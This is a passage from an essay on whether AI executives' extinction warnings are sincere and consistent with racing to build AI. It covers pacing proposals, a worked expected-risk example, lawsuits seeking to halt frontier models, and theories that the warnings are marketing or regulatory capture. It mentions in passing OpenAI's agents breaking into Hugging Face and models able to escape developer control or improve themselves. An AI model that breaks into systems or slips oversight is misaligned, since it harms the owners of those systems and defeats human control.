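Amodei had not always wanted that time. He wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to trying to learn about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls the essay "a real reversal", which is fair, though new facts can justify a reversal. Amodei's explanation is convincing for laboratory research,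 but less convincing for another benefit he now expects from pacing, more time for the public to deliberate about AI, because the public could have used that time in 2023 too.

By early December, Amodei had published a second "Pacing the Frontier" essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reviews the principles it proposes for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He is frustrated that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

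### The companies' defence

The usual defence is that others will build the technology anyway. If one company closes, its rivals will hire its researchers and take over its customers, and superintelligence will arrive at about the same time. Defenders also argue that a careful developer at the front lowers the risk. It may build superintelligence first and more safely, and it can show that safety is compatible with commercial success, so that other companies have to compete on safety too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Finally, they argue that only coordination can slow everyone, since no company can slow the others by stopping.

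Amodei also appeals to the benefits of AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He writes that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". A company can use either reason to justify building AI, but it can't combine them. If others will build AI anyway, they will presumably find the cures too, so a company that abstains deprives humanity of little. If nobody else would build it, abstaining would deprive humanity of the cures but also remove the danger.

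### A worked example

Suppose four companies are racing to build superintelligence and a fifth, more careful one is deciding whether to join them. Assume that only the first superintelligence matters and that every company in the race is equally likely to build it. The chance of extinction is 20% if one of the four builds it and 10% if the careful company does.

If the careful company stays out, the risk of extinction is 20%. If it joins, it has a one in five chance of winning, which would lower the risk to 10%, so the overall risk falls to 18% (four-fifths of 20%, plus one-fifth of 10%). In expectation, that reduction saves 164 million of the 8.2 billion people now alive. Someone terrified of AI could join the race for that reason.

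But a fifth competitor may make the other four hurry. If they cut back on testing and their risk rises from 20% to 25%, the overall risk with the careful company included is 22%. Joining then adds 164 million expected deaths, even though the company is much safer than its rivals.

| What happens | Risk if a rival wins | Risk if the careful company wins | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays out | 20% | – | 20% |
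| It joins and rivals carry on as before | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| It joins and rivals hurry | 25% | 10% | 22% |
| It joins and rivals copy its safety methods | 15% | 10% | 14% |

The harm outweighs the good once the rivals' risk rises above 22.5%. So a company half as risky as its rivals does more harm than good if it makes them more than an eighth more dangerous. That margin is small, and it depends on the assumption that only the winner matters. Franzen thinks comparably powerful AIs on humanity's side would help people fight a hostile one. If he is right, the careful company could do some good even if it came second.

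Whether a company is consistent depends on its own estimates. If it believes that joining lowers the risk to 18%, it can sincerely fear extinction and still build. If the true figure is 22%, the company is mistaken, perhaps disastrously, but still consistent. A company that believes joining raises the risk to 22% can't use this defence and needs some other reason to build.

The example is about joining the race, which most of these companies did years ago. A company that sped up the race by entering it can't slow it down again just by leaving, because its rivals have already sped up. So it could have been a mistake to found Anthropic and still be a mistake to close it now.

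### Which case is closer to the truth

The evidence is indirect because nobody can rerun history without Anthropic. The best-supported claim is that others will build AI anyway, at least if only one company stops. If Anthropic shut down, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX would still be developing advanced models.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals. It has promised to let in outside evaluators, and its model reports run to hundreds of pages. But Amodei admits, in a passage Ball quotes, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He describes the incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, as similar to OpenAI's though less severe. Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of behaving irresponsibly. He is only one witness and had not been at Anthropic long, but few people have worked at both.

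Hubinger's admission is more damaging to the defence, because a company can be careful about everything it knows how to do and still have no method for controlling superintelligence. Suppose its care would reduce the risk only to 18% if it won, instead of 10%. Joining would then lower the overall risk from 20% to 19.6%, and a rise in the rivals' risk to 20.5% would cancel the gain. Until somebody has a workable plan, an estimate nearer 18% than 10% seems at least as reasonable. Hubinger could reply that Anthropic is more likely than the others to find one.

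Amodei's own essay supports the critics on speed. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, so he accepts that going faster is more dangerous. He also says that AI is helping to build its successors at companies including Anthropic. Nobody knows how fast the other companies would be moving without Anthropic, and the choice between 18% and 22% depends on that.

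Safety practices show some signs of spreading between companies. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development, and six companies promised outside audits in the White House Accord. Anthropic's example may have helped, but so may the July incident and government pressure. The evidence for a race to the top would be stronger if the companies had adopted such measures before anyone got hacked.

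A company could also stay in business without trying to build the most capable model, so the defence so far is a stronger argument for staying in the race than for leading it. Amodei calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. If he is right, much safety research doesn't require a stronger model, and a company could do it while staying a little behind its rivals. It would lose sales, its chance of reaching superintelligence first, and perhaps influence over the industry. But that chance may not be worth much to a company that has no plan for controlling superintelligence.

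### Slowing everyone down

Suppose the five companies in the worked example could all agree to go slowly, and that this would cut the risk to 8%. The careful company would then prefer a general slowdown (8%) to racing (18%), and racing to dropping out alone (20%). It could therefore call for everyone to slow down and keep racing without contradicting itself. Similarly, a government in an arms race may want a treaty and keep buying missiles until it gets one.

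Such a company, unlike one that uses the defence as an excuse, should want rules that bind it as well as its rivals, and it should let outsiders check that it follows them. Amodei's stated position meets this test, since in his essay he asks governments to make outside evaluators compulsory for everyone. OpenAI's record is more mixed because Altman changed his mind about licensing.

The companies can't simply make a deal among themselves, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. By late September, Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were facing an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to coordinate a slowdown (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). However the court rules, the suit supports Amodei's point that governments would have to help.

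China is the other obstacle. In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that China was "several years behind" the United States in producing advanced AI chips in quantity. The extra year or two he wants would fit within that lead, but it would use up all of the one-year lead that Trump claimed in September, as Constantin reports. Amodei was talking about chips and Trump about AI as a whole. But if Amodei is right about how much chips matter, American companies together have more room to slow down than the talk of a race suggests.

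One company has also partly slowed down on its own. In September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Afterwards an OpenAI spokesperson said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The pause covers only part of OpenAI's work, and OpenAI announced it while facing the lawsuit, but it still makes it harder for other companies to claim that they can't stop alone. If rivals use the pause to pull ahead, that claim will look stronger. If they slow down too, that would show one company's restraint can spread without a formal agreement.

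### Objections to the defence

People should be suspicious of the defence because it lets those who offer it call a profitable choice a duty. Axios reported in September that Anthropic's stock-market listing, then only weeks away, could value the company at $2 trillion. Even a slower pace may be good business, since Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a costly race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch to investors. The defence may still be sound, but it depends on the company's estimates of its own carefulness and influence. People are bad at judging themselves when so much money is at stake, so those estimates should count for less than those of someone who owns no shares.

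The defence could also excuse almost anyone. A nerve gas dealer could say that other dealers would sell to the same customers with fewer questions, and we wouldn't excuse him. Each of the five AI companies can say it is the careful one, but they can't all be safer than the group's average. If they all reason this way, they all race, and each can blame the others for it.

The defence is only an excuse unless something would count against it. A company could say in advance what would make it stop, such as a particular failure in testing or evidence that its releases were making rivals hurry, and let outsiders judge whether that had happened. Embedded evaluators would help if they had enough access and were free to publish their findings.

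Other critics object that even a sound calculation doesn't give a company the right to act on it. People can stay off a plane they consider dangerous, but they can't opt out of a world with superintelligence, and nobody has asked most of them. In the worked example, the careful company lowers the overall risk from 20% to 18%, but two of those 18 percentage points come from its own machine. This is an improvement if only the number of deaths matters, but anyone who thinks it is especially wrong to kill people yourself, even to prevent more deaths, will object that the company is taking a one-in-fifty chance of killing everybody.

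The company could answer that people who already face a 20% risk would choose 18% if asked. They probably would if those were the only options, but they would surely prefer the 8% that comes with a general slowdown. That is a good reason to put more effort into getting a slowdown than into winning the race. I find this objection harder to answer than the charge of inconsistency, because it applies even if everything the company believes is true.

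### Reckless without being inconsistent

Recklessness ordinarily means knowingly taking a serious risk with other people's lives without a good enough reason. A company that thinks its work raises the chance of extinction from 20% to 22%, and continues for the money, is extremely reckless. It is still consistent, because its warnings are sincere, its estimates are compatible with each other, and it cares about profit more than it should.

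A company that believes the 18% figure may be reckless too, if it has never seriously tried to find out whether the figure is right. Drivers who assume they are safe after four drinks may be sincere, but they are still reckless. A company that privately thinks there is no risk and warns of it anyway is dishonest, but it isn't knowingly risking anyone's life.

"If you believed it, you would stop" combines a prediction about how people behave with a moral demand. The prediction is unreliable, since soldiers, smokers and mountaineers all carry on with things they know could kill them. The moral demand, that anyone who believed the warnings *ought* to stop, is much stronger, but a company that refuses to comply is guilty of a moral failing rather than a contradiction.

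### The lawsuit of November 2026

Four non-profit groups have taken this second accusation to court. On 12 November the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

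They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, and they also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health of the public or its enjoyment of property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- allowing AI systems to improve themselves recursively
- trying to build AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental work
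- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that can slip out of their developers' hands

In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the plaintiffs recount what the defendant companies have said about catastrophe and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They argue that the companies know the danger and have no realistic plan to prevent it. This argument depends on the warnings being sincere, because an executive who was only trying to impress investors would not have known of any such danger.

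However, they handle some of the warnings loosely. They write that the companies assign "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, including everyone's death. They quote Amodei's 25%, but that isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction. Hubinger's figure would have fit their description better. They also quote a Google DeepMind paper's warning of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", but that phrase describes how bad the outcome might be and gives no odds. And they take at face value Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, which seems to have been at least half a joke.

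More recently, according to the plaintiffs, Anthropic warned in a 10 November amendment to its stock-market listing documents that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry may be able to cover. Companies have a legal incentive to mention every serious risk in such documents, since investors can sue them for leaving one out. The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is likely, but the company would now find it difficult to tell a court that it never foresaw one.

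The plaintiffs also attack the claim that others will build AI anyway. They write that no other industry may treat its own development of products that "could kill us all" as inevitable. Suing five companies at once partly removes this excuse, because an order binding all five would leave none at a disadvantage to the others. It would also avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be following a court order rather than an agreement among themselves. But the order would not bind developers in China or elsewhere abroad, and it would stop the careful company along with the careless ones. An executive who believes the defence could fairly object on either ground.

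As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny. The case still consisted only of allegations when *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) covered it four days later. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately reply to reporters. Other suits against OpenAI were open in mid-November. The judge in Florida's case had not yet decided the state's request, and eight states that sued OpenAI in October want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values, Claims Journal reports.

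The companies may win on narrow legal grounds without discussing extinction. If they do have to discuss it, they could argue that the danger is real and that they are managing it responsibly, which would fit what Amodei has written. Or their lawyers could argue that the danger is too speculative for a court to act on. If a company argued that while its chief executive kept warning the public, it would come much closer to contradicting itself than it has by building AI.

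## Whether the warnings serve those who give them

Critics who call the warnings a business strategy say AI companies could use them to gain investors, customers and favorable rules. Even if the companies do make these gains, that doesn't show that the danger is small. Rejecting a claim because of its source, regardless of the evidence, is known as the genetic fallacy. A drug company has an obvious motive to report a side effect in a rival's pill, but the pill may still be dangerous.

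A warning from someone who benefits from giving it is weaker evidence for listeners who can't check the facts themselves, and simple arithmetic shows how much weaker.

### What a motive takes away from a warning

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and then hears a disinterested expert warn of it. The expert would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Out of 1,000 such dangers, the expert would warn of 90 of the 100 real ones and 90 of the 900 imaginary ones. Half of the warnings would be correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 50%.

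Suppose the expert runs a company that profits from alarm, and would warn 60% of the time even if there were no danger. The 90 correct warnings then come with 540 false ones, and a warning raises the listener's estimate of the chance of danger to only about 14%.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Listener's estimate after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 50% |
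| Gains from alarm | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Warns whatever the facts | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Loses money by warning | 50% | 2% | 74% |

The last row could describe an employee who forfeits shares by speaking out. He will often keep quiet even when the danger is real, and he will hardly ever give up a fortune to warn about an imaginary one. So when he does speak, listeners learn more from his warning than from a disinterested expert's.

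A bad motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but the warning still isn't evidence that the risk is low. If a listener puts the risk of extinction at 10% and hears a warning from someone who would give it whatever the facts, the estimate should stay at 10%. Listeners who raised their estimate to 50% because an executive warned them should lower it again after learning what the executive stands to earn, but that discovery gives no reason for a change to those who never relied on the executive.

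A speaker's motive also has no bearing on evidence that doesn't depend on their word. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face whether or not Amodei gains by writing about it.

### Warnings as advertising

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay complaining about academics and journalists who accepted technology companies' inflated claims and disputed only whether the effects would be good. If a company boasts that its product will transform society for the better, such a critic replies that it will transform society for the worse, so both tell the public that the product is enormously powerful.

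In the autumn of 2026 several writers went further and described the companies as the source of the alarm. Serazio (2026), a communication professor at Boston College, made the most careful version of this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risks can be real but thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Technology that could do that would also seem capable of ordinary work, such as answering a customer's emails.

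Those three words protect the theory from most objections, because evidence that the speakers are sincere can't refute a claim about the effect of their words. The same three words also make the accusation much weaker. If a sincere warning happens to impress investors, the speaker has done nothing dishonest, and the listener has no reason to discount the warning unless the speaker would have given it even if there were no danger.

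Serazio's own research does not fit the theory well. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. In these advertisements, AI organises book clubs and helps children write fan letters. So the companies sell convenience when they pay for the message and control it. He could answer that such commercials are for consumers, while talk of extinction is for investors and large corporate customers.

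In his Prospect essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball argues that the industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He says Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth itself. The real objection, he says, is to this framing, not to anyone's probabilities. He is right that interviewers often assume that the people who build AI must know best what it will do. But the industry didn't impose the extinction story, though it may have exploited it. The earlier warnings he mentions came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking and two researchers at a non-profit institute, none of whom was selling AI.

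Richard Seymour made a similar case in the socialist magazine Jacobin under the headline "AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch". In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by the left-wing Intercept, Lennard (2026) set aside the question of what the executives believe. She called their talk of existential risk "highly convenient" because it came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But an industry as unpopular as AI will be facing some controversy whenever an executive speaks, so the timing is weak evidence of a plan.

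### Warnings as a way to shape the rules

The theory of regulatory capture is about governments instead of customers. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put it in terms of "bootleggers and Baptists", a phrase the economist Bruce Yandle had made popular. When American states banned alcohol, Baptists supported the bans because they believed drink was evil, and bootleggers gained because they no longer had to compete with legal shops. Andreessen cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists, and executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. He thought the bootleggers usually get what they want.

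A safety law can benefit a large AI company by driving out smaller competitors. Suppose the law costs every AI company $10 million a year in tests and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to close, and the large company would pick up its customers. The large company could therefore support the law even if it thought the tests were useless.

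Andreessen also had a financial interest, because his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, which would bear the cost of such a law. That doesn't refute his argument, just as an executive's salary doesn't refute a warning.

His theory also allows for sincerity, since the Baptists mean what they say. Testing it requires looking at which rules the companies supported and who would have paid for them. If the warnings are instead mainly a sales pitch, as the advertising theory holds, they should have begun when there was something to sell, the biggest sellers should give them most often, and investors should welcome them.

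### Warnings from before the companies

In 1965, when nobody had such a machine to sell, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The executives' own warnings also go back a long way. Alexander found a 62-page record of an October 2013 conversation in which Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. Amodei did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

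By 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, and he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they could raise more money and win. Brockman would have had less reason to ask this if talking about danger had been an obvious way to raise money.

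This record is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent his fears to sell Claude. It is weaker evidence about what he says now, since someone can start with a sincere belief and later benefit from exaggerating it. The theory that the warnings are advertising is more plausible for recruitment than for sales, because early warnings did help to build the industry. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that promised to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, and that promise attracted donors and researchers who might have ignored another start-up.

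Sam Altman's record fits a commercial explanation better than Amodei's does. Altman published a blog post warning about superhuman machine intelligence ten months before OpenAI's launch. In November 2023, with ChatGPT a worldwide success, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. In a September 2024 essay, he predicted great prosperity and named only one drawback, changes in the job market. By September 2026 he was calling for a way to pace AI development. He may have changed his mind each time because of the evidence. But he warned most when OpenAI needed idealistic recruits and reassured people when it needed customers, so his statements alone should not change a listener's view of the risk much in either direction.

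The biggest sellers of AI mostly avoided the subject of extinction or ridiculed it, which suggests that it is not good advertising. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he was not at all worried about AGI, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia has probably made more money from AI than any other, said he had never worried about the technology.

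A more modest theory passes this test. It holds that a smaller company can present itself as the careful one, and gains if customers believe both that AI is dangerous and that its own models are safer. This describes Anthropic quite well and would explain why it talks about danger more than Nvidia does, but not why Amodei was talking about it in 2013.

Chamath Palihapitiya, one of the All-In hosts, claimed that Anthropic's warnings tend to come when it is raising money. But Anthropic has raised money so often that the pattern would appear by chance. If a company is looking for investors half the time, about half of its warnings will come during those periods even if the timing is unrelated. The claim also doesn't fit October 2024, when Amodei published a long essay on how wonderful the future with AI could be, partly to counter his reputation as a pessimist. The next month, Amazon agreed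 to invest another $4 billion.

### People with nothing to sell

If the companies had invented the danger, people outside them should be less worried than people inside. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 10% or more, and 72% wanted safety research to get more priority. He concludes that experts outside the big companies are "just as concerned" as those inside, but these figures can't show that because they include no separate result for company staff. They do show that worry is common among people with no AI product to sell.

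Alexander also points to the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of extinction, and the one who isn't worried, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked for Google until 2023. He resigned so that he could speak more freely, which suggests he thought his job made it harder to warn people. Academics can also gain attention, grants and book sales from alarm, but the sums involved are far smaller than those at stake in a stock-market listing.

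The best evidence that the warnings are sincere comes from employees who risked their own money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon's resignation probably cost him millions. Alexander says there are dozens of others. Alexander is not a neutral judge of them, since he and Kokotajlo wrote a well-known AI forecast together, but anyone can check that they left and what they said.

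Making a sacrifice for a belief shows that a person holds it, but people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, points out that Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, can testify to what his colleagues think but has no such authority on whether humanity will survive the decade. His testimony is therefore strong evidence that the warnings are not a marketing stunt, but much weaker evidence that the danger is real.

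### Which rules the companies wanted

The best evidence for the capture theory is that Altman asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. An established company might want licences because they can keep competitors out. Yet the next month TIME revealed that OpenAI had been lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act. A company that wanted regulation to keep competitors out would have had less reason to do that, unless it wanted only rules that it had designed.

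California provided a clearer test in 2024. A bill called SB 1047 would have required safety precautions from developers whose models cost more than $100 million to train, and exempted start-ups below that threshold. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic asked for changes that made it milder, then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

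In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a lighter successor, SB 53, which became law that September. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and its heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei also argued against a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. So when David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture that October, the company had just supported a law that cost it money and affected almost no start-ups.

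Sacks could reply that legislators can lower a threshold later, and that Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53 because it already published most of what the law requires. That is reasonable, since a company that has paid for precautions gains when the law makes its competitors pay for them too. But the competitors here are companies such as Meta and xAI, which can afford it. Someone sincerely worried about AI would also want a rule that stops rich companies from saving money on safety, so Anthropic's support for the bills doesn't show whether it acted from self-interest or belief. The bills do count against the claim that Anthropic is trying to crush small rivals.

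### Money and the backlash

AI companies, executives and investors have put large sums into both sides of the fight over regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side. These are individual commitments, not totals for the election campaign, but they don't suggest that the industry as a whole was buying regulation.

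Many AI safety organisations rely on philanthropy, much of it from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. Critics are entitled to mention this when such an organisation asks for their trust.

People who warn about AI should expect attacks on their motives. After Coxon's resignation in September 2026, a wave of posts on X accused them of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 of these posts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult", some linked AI safety to the "woke left", and others attacked METR, an organisation that tests AI models. All nine lines of attack were long-standing, and posts using each of them spiked straight after the resignation.

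Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the industry or the White House, including Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz and the All-In podcast. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". Johnston acknowledges that safety groups are also well funded, and concludes that the accusation applies to the accusers as much as to their targets.

Johnston founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises, so he isn't neutral. He used keywords to find accounts that attack AI safety, but didn't run the same analysis on accounts that promote it. One would also expect a sudden spike if hundreds of people had independently reacted to the biggest AI story of the year. Some of the loudest accounts had no known ties to the industry, and a few were on the left. He shows that people with a stake in the matter were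 prominent in the backlash, but not that anyone was directing it.

The earlier arithmetic also applies to reassurance, so anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares has to discount Andreessen's reassurances for the same reason. Suppose a disinterested expert would say there is nothing to worry about 90% of the time when that is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Hearing this from the expert should lower the estimate of the listener who starts at 10% to about 1%. If the speaker has invested in AI and would say it 60% of the time even if the danger were real, the estimate should fall only to about 7%.

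### What investors did

Serazio's mechanism could raise a company's share price even if investors believe the warning. For example, a chief executive might convince investors in a $1 trillion company that AI will be twice as profitable as they had thought, but that there is a 10% chance it will kill everyone, in which case the shares would pay nothing. The company would then be worth $1.8 trillion to them (nine-tenths of $2 trillion).

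But in September 2026 the executives were also asking for a slowdown. If investors expected that to halve the profits, the same company would be worth $900 billion, less than at the start. Lennard noted that AI stocks had fallen in the days of the warnings, when a successful sales pitch should have raised them. A few days of price changes can't prove anything, because too much else moves share prices, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet listed. Still, anyone who cites the companies' interest in their share prices as a motive has to explain why prices fell.

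*AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were due to start trading on 19 November. Even a very successful listing would be weak evidence that the warnings had helped the company, because investors would also be buying into one of the leading AI models and its revenue. A fairer test would compare how investors value two similar companies, only one of which talks about extinction, but no such pair exists.

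### When it is fair to discuss motives

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued over this question in a series of open letters that autumn. On 20 September Alexander used X to challenge Pinker to a public debate about AI. He complained that Pinker had said, or helped others say, that people who fear AI do so only because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid.

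Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined a formal debate because he thought such debates reward clever put-downs and reduce complicated questions to two sides. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity, but he still called most of the doomsday scenarios preposterous, such as the one in which an AI told to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. He insisted that he was attacking ideas and that Alexander was taking it personally. In the letter's subtitle he grants that the dangers of AI are real, so he is another critic who holds, without contradiction, that the dangers are real and the warnings exaggerated.

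Pinker's distinction between ideas and persons is sound, but he hasn't always kept to it. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him saying that people who worry about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit he meant was piling one doubtful assumption on another, which is a criticism of their reasoning, but the remark about membership criticizes who they are.

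Membership can still matter, whatever anyone's character, because members' warnings may not be independent. In the earlier example, a disinterested expert's warning raised the listener's estimate from 10% to 50%. A second expert who reached the same conclusion independently would raise it to 90%, but if the second only learned the argument from the first, the estimate should stay at 50%. Many people who warn about AI have read the same books and gone to the same meetings, so ten of their warnings may be worth only a little more than one. Pinker could have made that point without insulting anyone. A person's sex or domestic arrangements would matter only if they made that person more likely to warn of imaginary dangers, and a critic who brings them up ought to have evidence that they do.

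Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable". He promised to answer Pinker's arguments before attacking his conduct. Pinker's first argument was that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing from animals to humans to superintelligence, because every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level. He added that tests have found that people, rats and other animals that are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and that the same seems to be true of AI models.

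Alexander also brought up Pinker's record, saying that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much better. In 2022 the dispute was partly about models that couldn't add one trophy to two, and Alexander notes that an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. This is also an argument about a person, but it is fair because a forecaster's past errors affect how much anyone should trust the next forecast. Alexander stretches it a little, though. In 2023 Pinker wrote that he doubted AI would "improve exponentially", which leaves room for slower improvement. Even if Pinker underestimated what AI could do, he may still be right that it won't kill everyone.

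On 23 November Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, turned to Alexander's record. He opened by quoting a gruesome scene from *AI 2027*, the forecast Alexander helped write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He cited Alexander's estimates that the chance of human extinction by AI is between one in five and one in three, then remarked that 2027, the forecasters' most likely year when they published, was only about six weeks away. Their forecasts are a fair target, but readers could easily conclude that they had expected extinction in 2027. The scene takes place in mid-2030, and 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of the powerful AI that leads up to it.

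By then the two men were much closer on policy than in tone. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) observes that both think AI is dangerous, both want regulation and neither wants a ban. This slightly overstates their agreement, since Robbins also says that Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research failed. They disagreed mainly about how likely extinction is and whether anyone can estimate it. Pinker called Alexander's percentages "moods with decimal points". Neither man could settle those questions by examining the other's character.

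Their quarrel suggests that when a speaker gives an argument listeners can check, they should check it and disregard who is speaking. If he asks them to take his word, they may fairly ask about his financial interests, his record and whether he reached his view independently.

### How much each theory explains

The advertising theory explains very little about where the warnings came from, since they are older than the products, but it explains more about how companies use them. Anthropic can attract customers by calling a new model too dangerous for general release, which Altman accused it of doing when it launched Mythos. The theory may also explain why people at AI companies live so easily with a fear of extinction. An employee who believes that AI could end the world can feel that he is doing the most important job there is, whereas someone who believes that cars are ruining the planet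 will be unhappy working at a car factory.

Regulatory capture explains Altman's licensing proposal about as well as sincere worry does. It doesn't explain the companies' responses to later bills well, because they mostly fought rules that would have bound them, and the company most vocal about the risk supported rules that exempted its smallest rivals.

Neither theory explains the warnings from academics and from employees who left, which should carry the most weight. A sceptic who ignores every chief executive in the industry still has to address the warnings from Hinton and Bengio.

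A warning can be sincere and true even when the person giving it profits from it. Someone who sells flood insurance and lives beside the river may be frightened by a flood forecast, sell more policies because of it, and be right that the water is rising.

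## What extinction warnings do to their audience

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a committee of the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The same committee thought catastrophic risks were less likely but could not rule them out. Those views are compatible, and the concern about distraction is about how warnings affect the people who hear them, not about the size of the risk.

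Critics argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, use up trust people will need later, or cause panic and discourage the young. These are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against them.

### Testing for distraction

In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, *Nature* objected that extinction warnings distract from present harms: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, have since tested whether stories about extinction make people care less about those harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports their three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

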